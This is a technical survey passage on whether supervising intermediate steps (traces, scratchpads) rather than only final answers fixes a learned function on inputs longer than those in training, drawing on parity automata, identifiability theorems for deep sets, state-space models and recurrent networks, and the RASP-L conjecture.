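# Whether Supervising Intermediate Steps Pins Down a Learned Function Beyond Its Training Range

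## Background: learning a multi-step computation from answers or from traces

Trace supervision is a way of training a machine-learning model on problems that take several steps to solve. Each training example contains a problem, its answer, and the intermediate results that lead from one to the other. The main alternative is answer-only supervision, often called end-to-end supervision in the literature, which leaves out the intermediate results. The goal of both is a model that correctly answers problems outside its training data.

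The choice between training on answers and training on traces matters a good deal when the new problems are longer than the old ones. A model can match every sum of eight-digit numbers in its training data and still fail on ten-digit numbers, because many functions agree with addition on short numbers but differ from it on long ones. Answers to short problems cannot distinguish these functions from addition, but intermediate results can rule out at least some of them, since a function must then produce the correct steps as well as the correct answer.

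### Terms

Here, *x* is the input, *z* is the sequence of intermediate results, and *y* is the final answer. The recorded sequence *z* is the trace, also known as a chain of thought or a scratchpad. A learner picks its function from a fixed set called the hypothesis class. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) let every function in the class return both a trace and an answer, so two functions can agree on all answers and still differ in their traces. They distinguish the probability that the answer is wrong from the probability that the answer or the trace is wrong. Training on traces reduces the second error rate, but only the first matters at test time. The second is never smaller than the first, so a function with perfect traces on some range of inputs also has perfect answers there.

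Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, stress that the test is the same under both kinds of supervision, with the learner predicting the final answer for a new input. They compare the difference in training to two students learning mathematics from a master, one who sees only the finished proofs and another who also sees the ideas and false starts that came before them.

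A task is realizable if the hypothesis class contains its true function, trace included. Much of the theory assumes this. The condition is stronger than requiring only correct answers, because a class may contain a function that gets every answer right but none that produces the right steps.

Most multi-step computations repeatedly apply one rule, called the step function. For a machine with internal states, the step function maps the current state and the next input symbol to the next state. For a language model, it maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the language-model form. The model applies the function *T* times, starting from the input and appending each output to the text, and the last token is the answer.

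Joshi and colleagues assume that the same step function acts at every position, a property called time-invariance, whereas in Eran Malach's earlier framework each step has its own function. Language models are time-invariant, since the same weights produce every token. Under Malach's looser assumption, examples with *T* steps carry no information about step *T* + 1, so the learner cannot solve longer problems however many examples it sees.

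Length generalization is success on inputs, or chains of steps, longer than any in training. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, define it strictly, requiring a model trained on sequences up to length *T* to make zero error at every length. They also assume unlimited data from the training range. This is unrealistic, but it removes the problem of having too few examples and leaves only the question of what short examples can determine.

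### Sixteen candidate machines

Computing parity is a small example that shows what a trace can do. The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an even or odd number of ones. A machine can compute it by reading the bits from left to right and keeping track of one of two states, *even* or *odd*. It starts in *even*, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. Its final state is the answer.

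Suppose the learner knows the two states, the starting state and how to read off the answer, but not the four transitions, which are from *even* on 0, from *even* on 1, from *odd* on 0 and from *odd* on 1. Each transition has two possible destinations, so the hypothesis class contains 2⁴ = 16 machines. This is a small version of a class that Altabaa and colleagues study, which contains all finite-state machines over a given set of states. The trace in their setting is the sequence of visited states.

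Suppose the learner now gets one training string, 1010, with the trace *odd, odd, even, even*. The first entry shows that a 1 takes *even* to *odd*, which cuts the candidates from 16 to 8. The second shows that a 0 leaves *odd* unchanged, which cuts them to 4. The third shows that a 1 takes *odd* back to *even*, which cuts them to 2, and the fourth shows that a 0 leaves *even* unchanged, which cuts them to 1. The trace identifies the machine because the string uses every transition.

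With the answer alone the learner knows only that 1010 ends in *even*. Any machine that gets there passes, by whatever route. Four routes are possible:

| States visited on 1010 | Transitions this fixes | Machines that take this route |
|---|---|---|
| even, even, even, even | the two out of *even* | 4 |
| even, odd, odd, even | all four | 1 |
| odd, even, odd, even | *even* on 1, *odd* on 0 | 4 |
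| odd, odd, even, even | all four | 1 (the parity machine) |

Ten machines remain, and nine of them are wrong. The four in the first row never leave *even*, so they output "even" for every string, which is wrong for the single bit 1 and for half the strings of any length.

The choice of string matters too. The trace of 1111 is *odd, even, odd, even*, which leaves 4 candidates where its answer alone leaves 12. But the string has no zeros, so its trace does not constrain either transition on 0, and a string of a million ones would leave the same 4 candidates. The count also depends on time-invariance, meaning that every position uses the same table of transitions. If each position had its own table, the trace of 1010 would fix one entry in each of four tables, leaving 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations for those positions and no constraint on the fifth.

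This example favors answer-only supervision because the machine's state is also its answer, so the answers for 1, 10, 101 and 1010 together give the trace of 1010. In most computations, the final answer reveals much less of the state. The example is also easy under either kind of supervision because the class is tiny. If machines can have enough states to count, the class will include one that tracks parity correctly for ten bits and then never changes its state again. No answer on a string of ten bits or fewer can distinguish it from a correct parity machine. Within the class of sixteen, the four transitions fully specify the machine, so a learner that has them can process a string of any length. Richer classes allow the same inference only under further conditions.

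### Scratchpads, and two reasons why they help

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work*, and present practice owes a lot to it. They further trained pre-trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on text with the working written out. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The training sums had one to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely at every size tested, while models with one improved steadily as they grew. The paper uses the word "trace" for its second task, running Python programs, in which the model had to write down each executed line and the values of the variables after it. On simple synthetic programs, this raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model from 20% to 41.5%. But with only 374 real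 programming tasks to learn from, the tracing model got 5% of the outputs right, against 10% for a model that predicted them directly.

Nye and colleagues listed four likely advantages of a scratchpad. The model can spend more computation on harder problems and store intermediate results in the text. Small errors should compound less, because each state has to become a definite token. People can also inspect the working to find mistakes. All four concern what happens when the model runs, not whether the steps help the learner choose the right function. The experiments could not separate these benefits from a benefit to learning, since the scratchpad models both saw steps in training and wrote steps at test time.

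The two benefits are distinct, though discussions of chain of thought often conflate them. Extra computation matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which caps how many operations it can perform one after another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that written steps lift this cap, since a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a logic circuit with *T* gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little power, while a linear number adds significant power on sequential problems. Li and colleagues also point out that language models improve when merely prompted to think step by step, and even when the worked examples in the prompt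 contain wrong steps. These improvements are hard to attribute to better information.

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that a learner would find them from data. A trace gives the learner extra information for that search. Parity is a convenient test case because Li and colleagues found that a single layer can compute it without any written steps, yet a trace can still make it much easier to learn. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) both showed this for a harder version in which only certain unknown positions count.

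Two further experiments nearly separate the benefits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. For one model, they included the intermediate steps in the training data, then deleted a few more tokens of those steps at each pass until only the problem and the product were left. By the end, this model wrote no steps and got every product right. A model of the same size trained only on answers got less than 1% right, as did a much larger one. The first model had more information to learn from than the other two, but no extra room to write once it was trained.

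Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried something like the reverse in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, extra internal steps to carry out before answering grade-school word problems.

| Training of GPT-2 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no extra steps | 18.7% |
| Answers only, extra internal steps added in stages | 18.7% |
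| Extra internal steps added in stages, with written steps as supervision | 31.2% |
| Full written trace | 43.1% |

The added computation did not help until the training data included examples of how to use it. This result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, and it reflects only what the model learned to use when trained on answers, which may be less than what the extra steps could have done. Even so, added computation alone does not explain the gains from traces.

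Whether a trace determines a function is a question about information, but it has mattered more in practice since 2021, as traces have moved from experiments into standard training. Altabaa and colleagues describe traces as a core component of how developers train large language models, and Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, report that their use in training is now widespread. Takanami and Pehlevan add that a model in use may need to reason for more steps than any training trace contained, and that the extra steps can make its answers worse.

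### Three questions in one

To ask whether traces settle what a model does beyond its training range is really to ask three things:

1. Do the traces leave only one function in the hypothesis class, as 1010 did for the parity machine?
2. If so, does training find that function? A neural network does not cross candidates off a list. It adjusts its weights a little at a time to reduce its error, and it may settle somewhere else.
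3. Does the function survive long chains? A learned step is usually only approximately right, and the model feeds the result of each step into the next.

Counting is enough to answer the first question in the parity example. The example can't be used to answer the other two, because its learner checks all sixteen candidates and the machine that remains never makes a mistake.

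## When final answers fix the function and when they do not

In the parity example, the class is so small that the final answers for 0, 1, 10 and 11 single out the right machine. In a rich enough class, however many short problems the learner sees answered, more than one function still fits the answers.

### A wrong function that fits all the data

Ahuja and Mansouri use a short construction to show that final answers on the training range may not determine the function on longer inputs. Let *f* be the true function and *T* the longest training length. Let *h* equal *f* on inputs up to length *T* and *f* + *c* on longer inputs, where *c* is a nonzero constant. Since *h* makes no error on the training range, more data from that range cannot distinguish it from *f*.

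The argument works only if *h* belongs to the hypothesis class, and in flexible classes it does. Ahuja and Mansouri start with deep sets, networks that transform each element of the input separately, add up the results and transform the sum, so the order of the elements doesn't affect the output. With no limit on the two transformations, deep sets can represent a very large family of functions that don't depend on order. Adding a constant to the output for long inputs doesn't make order matter, so a class that contains every such function contains both *f* and *h*. The same argument covers transformers, because a transformer whose attention doesn't depend on the current token behaves much like a deep set. It also covers recurrent networks, which with enough capacity can approximate almost any function of a sequence up to a given length.

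This proves only that a bad solution exists. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that a fuller argument would require showing that gradient descent can reach one, which they leave to future work.

Ahuja and Mansouri's experiments suggest that training tends to avoid the shifted function, which is a problem when the true function contains the shift. They tested this with a deep set whose outputs rose by 0.2 once the sequence passed a cutoff at length 5. The learner's network was large enough to represent the shift, and after training on sequences longer than the cutoff, its loss on long sequences was 0.002. After training only on shorter ones, its loss on long sequences was 0.007, because it had learned the function without the shift and kept applying it. A transformer failed in the same way when the shift was 0.1 and came after length 10. Ahuja and Mansouri attribute this to the training procedure's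 bias toward simple functions.

That bias would have produced the right function if the true function had no shift. But the short training data are identical in the two cases, so a learner that extrapolates correctly in one must fail in the other. The choice between the two functions has to come from something besides the data, such as a restriction that keeps *h* out of the class or a preference among the functions that fit.

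### Parameters, representations and behavior

"Fixing the function" can mean fixing only a model's answers, or also fixing the hidden states that produce them. For example, suppose a model's hidden state is a single number. At each step it halves the state and adds the new input, and its answer is the state. A second model halves its state and adds three times the input, then divides by three before answering. Its states are always three times as large, but its answers are the same on every input of every length, so it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which model produced them.

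Answers therefore fix the parameters of such a model only up to symmetries like this one. Larger networks have more of these symmetries. In some of them, any invertible change of coordinates in the hidden state leaves the answers unchanged if the surrounding weights compensate for it. In others, only reordering the hidden units leaves the answers unchanged.

Identifying the representation is a weaker requirement. Linear identification means that the learned hidden state equals the true one multiplied by a fixed matrix, as it does here with a factor of 3. Permutation identification is stricter, since the learned state must contain the same numbers as the true one, perhaps in a different order.

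Length generalization requires neither, only that every hypothesis that fits the training data give the same answers at every length, because the test measures only answers. A model can answer correctly at every length with a representation quite unlike the true one. For example, a machine that counts ones modulo four and answers "even" when the count is 0 or 2 computes parity perfectly, but its four states can't be matched one-to-one with *even* and *odd*. Recovering the true representation on short inputs is also not enough for length generalization, since the shifted function *h* can have the same representation on those inputs.

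In a workshop abstract of the same work, Ahuja and Mansouri nonetheless say that length generalization requires a linear or permutation match (which one depends on the architecture). This is true of the classes they study, where the hidden state has no room for redundant copies, but not of classes with spare capacity, as the four-state parity machine shows.

### One unknown number

Even when the class of functions is restricted, final answers may not determine the function if the training data are too uniform. Suppose a model starts with a state of zero and, at each step, multiplies the state by an unknown factor *λ* and adds the next input. Its answer is the final state, and *λ* is the only free parameter. Suppose also that every training input has length 3 and that only its first entry is nonzero.

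For the input 1, 0, 0, the states are 1, *λ* and *λ*². If the answer is 0.25, then *λ* is either 0.5 or −0.5. Changing the first entry only rescales the equation, so the same two candidates remain.

| Factor | Answer at length 2 | Length 3 (seen in training) | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |

Both models fit the data perfectly but disagree at length 4. Longer training examples don't necessarily help. The models agree at every odd length, so training on inputs of this form at length 99 would not rule out either one.

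A trace identifies *λ* directly because the middle state is *λ* itself. Final answers can also identify it if the inputs are better chosen. For the input 0, 1, 0 the final answer is *λ*, and for 1, 1, 0 it is *λ*² + *λ*, which equals 0.75 for one candidate and −0.25 for the other. The learner needs data in which the factor is applied an odd number of times as well as an even number, and a nonzero second input provides that without any intermediate result.

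The ambiguity can be much worse with a larger state. Suppose the state is a point in the plane, the factor is a 2 × 2 matrix, and in the final answers two steps return every point to its start. Any reflection fits, and there are infinitely many because the axis can point in any direction. These matrices generally give different answers after three steps.

### When answers suffice: the state-space theorem

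Ahuja and Mansouri prove that answers are enough for a much larger relative of this model. A state-space model keeps a vector as its state and updates it linearly:

*h*ₜ = Λ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ, *y*ₜ = *ρ*(*h*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the state, and *y*ₜ is the answer for the sequence so far. The matrix Λ carries the state forward, *B* brings in the new input, and *ρ* turns the state into an answer. The learner is not given Λ, *B* or *ρ*.

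The theorem assumes that the true function belongs to the class. Inputs, states and answers all have the same dimension *n*, the matrices Λ and *B* are invertible, and *ρ* is smooth with a smooth inverse. The learner matches the answers at every length from 1 to *T*, where *T* is at least 2. The first input ranges over all of *n*-dimensional space. At some length *i* between 2 and *T*, the training sequences must include *i* × *n* linearly independent ones, the most possible for sequences of *i* × *n* numbers. The inputs must also fill solid regions, not just thin curves or isolated points, a condition that most of the paper's theorems share.

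Write Λ′, *B*′ and *ρ*′ for what the learner finds. The proof runs as follows.

1. At length 1 the answers match, so *ρ*(*Bx*₁) = *ρ*′(*B*′*x*₁) for every *x*₁. Both output functions are invertible, so each true state *Bx*₁ corresponds to exactly one learned state *B*′*x*₁. The matrix *C* = *B*′*B*⁻¹ takes the one to the other. Since *x*₁ takes every value, so does the state, and hence *ρ*(*z*) = *ρ*′(*Cz*) for all *z*.

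2. At length *i* the true state is *Bx*ᵢ + Λ*Bx*ᵢ₋₁ + … + Λⁱ⁻¹*Bx*₁, and the learned state has the same form with primes. Matching answers now mean that the learned state is *C* times the true one. Both sides are linear in the inputs, and the equation holds for a full set of independent sequences, so the coefficients must agree one by one. This gives *B*′ = *CB* and Λ′*B*′ = *C*Λ*B*.

3. Replacing *B*′ by *CB* in the last equation gives Λ′*CB* = *C*Λ*B*. Since *B* and *C* are invertible, Λ′ = *C*Λ*C*⁻¹.

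4. When Λ′ multiplies itself, the inner factors *C*⁻¹*C* cancel, so Λ′ʲ = *C*Λʲ*C*⁻¹ for every power *j*, including powers that no training example used. The learned state is therefore *C* times the true state at every length. By step 1, *ρ*′ turns that into the right answer.

The parameters remain unknown, since any invertible *C* works. The representation is fixed only up to a linear map, but the behavior is fixed completely. Only step 4 involves longer sequences, and it needs no further data because the same Λ acts at every step of the sequence.

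The scalar example violates two of the theorem's conditions. The learner receives answers only at length 3, and the inputs vary in one direction, while the theorem requires three.

The theorem depends heavily on two of the remaining assumptions. The first is that *ρ* is invertible and the state has no more dimensions than the answer, so every answer contains the entire state in unknown coordinates. The second is that the learner sees an answer for every prefix of the sequence, which makes its data close to a trace. Most multi-step problems do not meet these assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

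In Ahuja and Mansouri's setup, the unbounded first input lets the training data reach every possible state at length 1. Without it, a model can have the right step function and still give wrong answers on long inputs, because it reads the larger states incorrectly. Suppose the model adds up inputs that lie between 0 and 1. The state is at most 10 after ten inputs, but it can reach 20 after twenty. If training stops at ten inputs, a smooth and invertible *ρ*′ can match *ρ* exactly up to 10 and then diverge from it.

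### Deep sets, transformers and recurrent networks

They prove similar results for three other kinds of network, again assuming that the true function belongs to the class.

| Class | How it computes the answer | What training must cover | Recovery of the hidden representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep set | one linear layer and a fixed activation, applied to a sum over elements | each element's full range; *T* ≥ 1 | linear |
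| One-block transformer | the same, applied to an average over pairs of tokens | the full range of every pair; *T* ≥ 2 | linear |
| State-space model | any smooth invertible function of a linearly updated state | unbounded first input, independent sequences; *T* ≥ 2 | linear |
| Recurrent network | one linear layer and a sigmoid, applied to a state that also passes through a sigmoid | solid regions of inputs; *T* ≥ 2 | permutation |

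The deep-set result asks least of the data. Let *φ* be the true transformation of a single element and *ψ* the learned one, and let *B* and *A* be the matrices in the two output layers. The activation is known and invertible, so equal answers mean equal inputs to it:

*A*(*ψ*(*x*₁) + … + *ψ*(*x*_T)) = *B*(*φ*(*x*₁) + … + *φ*(*x*_T)).

If one element varies while the others stay fixed, both sides must change by the same amount, so *Aψ*(*x*) and *Bφ*(*x*) can differ only by a constant. Over *T* elements, the difference adds up to *T* times that constant, which must be zero for the equation to hold. Each element's contribution is therefore fixed, and a longer sequence only adds more contributions of the same kind. This holds even when all the training answers come from sequences of a single length. A sign ambiguity like the one in the scalar example cannot arise, because a deep set adds up the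 outputs of its unknown function and never applies the function repeatedly.

The training data only has to cover each element's range separately. Even if the training sequences include only a small part of the possible combinations, the theorem guarantees correct answers on the rest and at other lengths.

The bending problem does not affect this theorem, because the activation is fixed and the learner has no freedom in how it maps large sums to outputs. Ahuja and Mansouri also prove a version in which the output function can be any smooth invertible map. For this version, they assume that the elements lie in a closed, bounded cube and that the transformed elements range over the whole output space. Taken literally, these conditions cannot both hold, because a continuous function on such a cube has a bounded range. The proof works for elements with unbounded range. For bounded elements, an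 output function that bends beyond the largest training sum is a counterexample. Their more general theorem for transformers makes the same two assumptions.

For the one-block transformer, the argument is similar but uses pairs of tokens in place of single elements. It covers several simple forms of attention, but not standard softmax attention or the layer normalization that real transformers use. Training sequences up to length *T* contain no pair of tokens *T* or more apart, so if the effect of one token on another depends on the distance between them, the effect at those distances remains unknown. Ahuja and Mansouri therefore require that distant tokens have no effect on each other and that the training sequences are long enough to cover every distance that matters.

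The recurrent network applies a sigmoid *σ*, an S-shaped function, to its state at each step, which removes most of the freedom in the choice of coordinates. Matching the answers at length 1 gives an equation of the form *σ*(*Vy*) = *Uσ*(*y*), where *U* and *V* are unknown matrices. Because the sigmoid is curved, the only invertible solutions have *U* and *V* equal to the same permutation. The hidden units are then fixed up to their order, and the answers at length 2 fix the matrix that carries the state forward.

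Ahuja and Mansouri prove versions of all four results for discrete tokens, which is the case that matters for language.

### What trained models did

These theorems describe every function that fits the data perfectly, so any training method that achieves a perfect fit must generalize. Ahuja and Mansouri tested how well networks generalize when they fit the data only approximately. They drew a random network from each class to serve as the true function and trained a second network of the same architecture to match its outputs. The training set had about 2.6 million sequences of at most 10 tokens, with each token a vector of 20 numbers between 0 and 1. They tested the trained networks on sequences of up to 100 tokens.

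The error stayed small at every length, between roughly 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. The test for linear identification measured how well a linear map predicts one hidden representation from the other, using *R*², which equals 1 for a perfect prediction. Separate runs used discrete tokens, in which each number took one of five values.

| Model | *R*² at length 20 | *R*² at length 100 | Error at length 10, discrete tokens (millionths) | Error at length 90, discrete tokens (millionths) |
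|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep set | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3.48 | 52.7 |
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.72 | 48.8 |
| State-space model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 4.06 |
| Recurrent network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 1.3 |

The representations matched almost as well at ten times the training length as at twice that length. Some of the models didn't meet the theorems' assumptions. The output functions had two hidden layers, while most of the theorems allow only one linear layer, and one of the transformers used softmax attention. Because the inputs were bounded, the output functions could in principle have been nonlinear. Training didn't produce such functions, which suggests that its bias toward simple functions contributed to the match.

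The discrete runs show that the learned functions are only approximately right. Errors were 6 to 28 times larger at length 90 than at length 10, though still tiny.

The setting is favorable because the true function was always a network that the learner could represent. When Ahuja and Mansouri removed this advantage, for example by training a recurrent network on the outputs of a transformer, the predictions followed the true outputs up to length 10 and then diverged. A close fit on the training range did not indicate that the model would be correct beyond it.

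### Finite classes and the length that separates them

Ahuja and Mansouri also prove a result that requires almost no assumptions about the architecture. If the function class is finite and contains the true function, there is some length *T*₀ such that a perfect fit on sequences longer than *T*₀ guarantees correct answers at every length.

The proof is short. Each function in the class either matches the truth at every length or first goes wrong at some length. The list of these first lengths is finite, so it has a largest entry, and training beyond that length eliminates every function that ever goes wrong. The remaining functions may have different weights, but they all give the same answers.

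Every network on a real computer belongs to a finite class, because its weights have finite precision. Final answers alone would therefore always fix the function if the training sequences were long enough, but the required length, *T*₀, may be enormous. For example, if a finite class contains copies of the shifted function with cutoffs at 10, 100 and 1,000, *T*₀ must be greater than 1,000. Larger cutoffs are possible too, and although the class is finite, it can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ members with just a thousand 16-bit weights. Ahuja and Mansouri contrast this with their structured classes, where a length of two or three is enough.

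A variant covers networks with continuous weights. It requires that a small change in the weights has only a small effect on the output, with the same bound at every length. A finite grid of weight settings can then approximate the whole class. For some *T*₀, every grid setting with error at most *ε* at each length up to *T*₀ also has error at most *ε* at all greater lengths. For recurrent networks, Ahuja and Mansouri's condition makes the influence of early inputs fade at every step. This excludes tasks such as parity, where the first bit matters as much as the last. They note that their learner for this variant is not computationally practical.

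For finite automata, the kind of machine in the parity example, the separating length has an exact formula. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) uses the classical bound that if two automata with at most *n* states each ever disagree, they disagree on some string of length at most 2*n* − 2.

The proof sorts the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in all, into groups. Two states are in the same group if starting from either one gives the same answers on all strings up to a given length. With only the empty string, there are two groups, the states that answer yes and those that answer no. Each time the maximum length increases by one, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. Since there can't be more than 2*n* groups, the splitting ends by length 2*n* − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that length, the machines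 give the same answers on every string.

For two-state machines the bound is 2, which is consistent with the four short strings that were enough to identify parity. Larger classes need longer strings. A machine that tracks parity for ten bits and then freezes needs 21 states, and the bound for the class of all machines with up to 21 states is 40. The bound assumes that the learner sees every string up to the given length, which for 20-state machines means about 550 billion binary strings.

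A learner that favors simple machines can often manage with much shorter training strings. Chen, Ma and Li study a learner that always returns the simplest hypothesis that fits, which for automata means the one with the fewest states. If the true machine has *c* states, the smallest one that fits has at most *c*, so strings up to length 2*c* − 2 are enough even when the class contains every finite automaton. When parity is the true function, this learner never returns the freezing machine, because a smaller machine also fits. But it also returns parity when the freezing machine is the true one, until it sees strings of eleven bits.

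In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner can identify the correct function in any class whose members a program can list one by one. If the learner returns the first listed hypothesis consistent with the data, it will eventually settle on the correct one as the training strings get longer. Gold's result does not specify how long the strings must be. Chen, Ma and Li show that a sufficient length is computable exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. One direction follows because an algorithm that computes the length can then compare the two descriptions on all strings up to it. No algorithm can decide this for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets. A sufficient length always exists for these grammars, but no program can compute it in general.

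Such a threshold may be visible in practice. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) describes experiments on addition by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers. Training with 30-digit sums did produce generalization to 60 digits, and beyond a certain point more data made little difference. The length of the training examples mattered more than their number or the size of the model.

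### The RASP-L conjecture

For automata, counting states is a natural measure of simplicity. For transformers the best-known proposal uses programs. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do, and RASP-L is a restricted version that keeps to operations a transformer can readily learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

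- a transformer can represent the true function;
- a short RASP-L program can compute it;
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture matches a good deal of experimental evidence. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalize to longer inputs on counting, finding the most common element, sorting, and copying a sequence of distinct tokens, all of which have short programs. They have trouble with addition, parity, and copying sequences whose tokens may repeat, for which no such program is known. Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to achieve what they report as the first strong length generalization on parity and addition for transformers trained from random weights.

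The conditions closely match the theorems' requirements. The first is realizability. The second rules out the shifted function *h*, because a program for *h* is a program for *f* plus extra lines that check the length and add a constant, and a learner that prefers short programs will choose *f*. The third requires sufficiently diverse data. If the true function itself contains the shift, short inputs are not diverse enough, because the shorter program without the extra lines fits them too. Uniform data also fail this condition. In the scalar example, inputs with a single nonzero entry are consistent with a wrong hypothesis that is no more complicated than the right one.

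But the diversity condition is hard to use. To check it, one must already know that no short program fits the training data but fails beyond it, which is most of what the conjecture is supposed to predict. Ahuja and Mansouri consider the condition too strong and replace it with requirements one can check from the data, such as which inputs occur and how long they are. They describe their theorems as simplified versions of the conjecture.

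Later work has proved versions of the conjecture for idealized learners, mostly using a related language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count the positions so far that satisfy certain conditions and compare the counts. A program for brackets nested at most four deep checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end. According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learning procedure for transformers generalizes to longer strings on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. Like Gold's theorem, this result holds in the limit and doesn't establish how long the training strings must be.

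The lengths needed depend heavily on the kind of program. For programs with one layer of counting, Chen, Ma and Li proved that a length quadratic in the program's precision, roughly the size of its largest constant, is enough. They also proved a bound for two layers under additional restrictions. Yang and colleagues showed that without those restrictions no computable bound exists. A two-layer program can encode a polynomial equation, using the number of times each letter occurs as the value of an unknown, so that it accepts some string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. To distinguish this program from one that rejects everything, the learner must see a string that encodes a solution. A computable limit on the length of such strings would give an algorithm for deciding which equations have solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists.

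Yang and colleagues do find a bound for transformers with fixed precision, which real ones have. Training on strings up to a length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case at least one string must be that long. The number of strings up to that length is doubly exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the number of examples needed to exponential in the size of the smallest program, and shows that this bound is tight. The reduction comes from using highly repetitive strings, which can be very long and still have short descriptions. The paper describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalization in transformers so far. These numbers may be manageable for a short program, but learning a long one from final answers, though possible in principle, would require far more data than anyone could collect.

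All of these bounds assume a learner that searches for the simplest program and finds it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions this assumption. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one with random initial weights probably begins by chaotically mixing many computations. If so, the transformer might not learn a short program easily even when one exists.

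Some of the failures on parity and addition disappear when the architecture repeats the same computation. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* gives programs for parity, addition and copying that repeat one RASP-L program, with the number of rounds depending on the problem. It also trains a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, supervising only the final answer but matching the number of rounds to each problem. This transformer generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives in the comparison. As in the state-space theorem, the architecture guarantees that every step uses the same rule, so the learner only has to find that rule.

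## How matching each step can fix the function at every length

A parity machine applies the same step function to every bit it reads. For a string of 100 bits, the final answer gives the learner one labelled example of a complicated function, while the trace gives it 100 labelled examples of the simple step function, each pairing a state and an input bit with the next state. If those examples determine the step function for every state and input that can occur, they also determine the whole computation at every length.

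### The induction argument

Let *g* be the true step function, so the state after *t* inputs is *s*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), and let *r* be the readout, which turns the last state into the answer. The learner has its own functions *g*′ and *r*′ and starts from the same state *s*₀. Suppose *g*′ agrees with *g* on every state-input pair that can occur at any length, and *r*′ agrees with *r* on every state that can occur.

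1. Before any input, both machines are in *s*₀.
2. If both are in the same state after *t* − 1 inputs, they apply their step functions to the same pair of state and input. The functions agree on that pair, so the machines are in the same state after *t* inputs.
3. The states therefore agree after any number of inputs, and *r*′ turns the last one into the right answer.

The argument holds for *g*′ from any class, whether it is a table, a short program or a network with billions of weights. The theorems for final answers required a small class or a linear update to exclude functions that are right on short inputs and wrong on long ones. The written states also have fixed names, so *g* and *g*′ can't differ by an unknown change of coordinates, although many different settings of a network's weights can still compute the same *g*′.

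The difficulty lies in the supposition. Matching the training traces has to make *g*′ agree with *g* wherever a longer input will take the machine. Five premises are enough for this:

- The trace shows the full state, meaning everything about the past that later steps depend on.
- The step function is time-invariant, in the learned model as well as in the true one.
- The training traces cover every kind of step that longer inputs need.
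- The learned function matches the traces exactly.
- The data fix the readout.

Each premise rules out a simple way to fail, but a model can violate some of them and still answer correctly, for instance if its only error is in a step that never affects an answer.

### A counterexample to each premise

Suppose the task is to decide whether the number of ones in a string is divisible by four, and the trace records only whether the count so far is even or odd. If the training strings have at most seven bits, a machine that counts the ones and answers yes only for 0 and 4 matches every trace and answer, but it is wrong for strings with eight ones. If the trace instead records the count modulo four, and the learner's next state depends only on that record and the next bit, strings of up to four bits are enough to rule this machine out, because they show that a 1 takes the count from 3 back to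 0.

Without time-invariance, the objection to answer-only training applies fully to step supervision too. A parity model that stops updating after ten bits produces perfect traces on strings of up to ten bits, so more traces of those lengths cannot reveal the error. This is the shifted function again, with the shift inside the step function.

Even a language model that uses the same weights for every token can violate this premise, because a fixed function of the whole text can count the tokens and behave differently after the tenth. This does not affect the theorems of Joshi and colleagues, which fix the number of steps in advance and use the same number in training and testing. On chains longer than those in training, however, using the same function at every position does not guarantee that the model follows the same rule at each step. A safer design gives the model only the last state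 and the next input, so that nothing it receives depends on how many steps came before.

Parity traces that omit one transition don't determine the machine. Suppose the ones in every training string come in adjacent pairs, as in 0110 or 11011, except that a single 1 may end the string. The parity machine then never reads a 0 while it is in *odd*. It fits all such traces, but so does one other of the sixteen candidate machines, in which a 0 sends *odd* back to *even*. The wrong machine answers "even" for the string 10. It is wrong on a quarter of two-bit strings, three eighths of three-bit strings and about half of long random ones.

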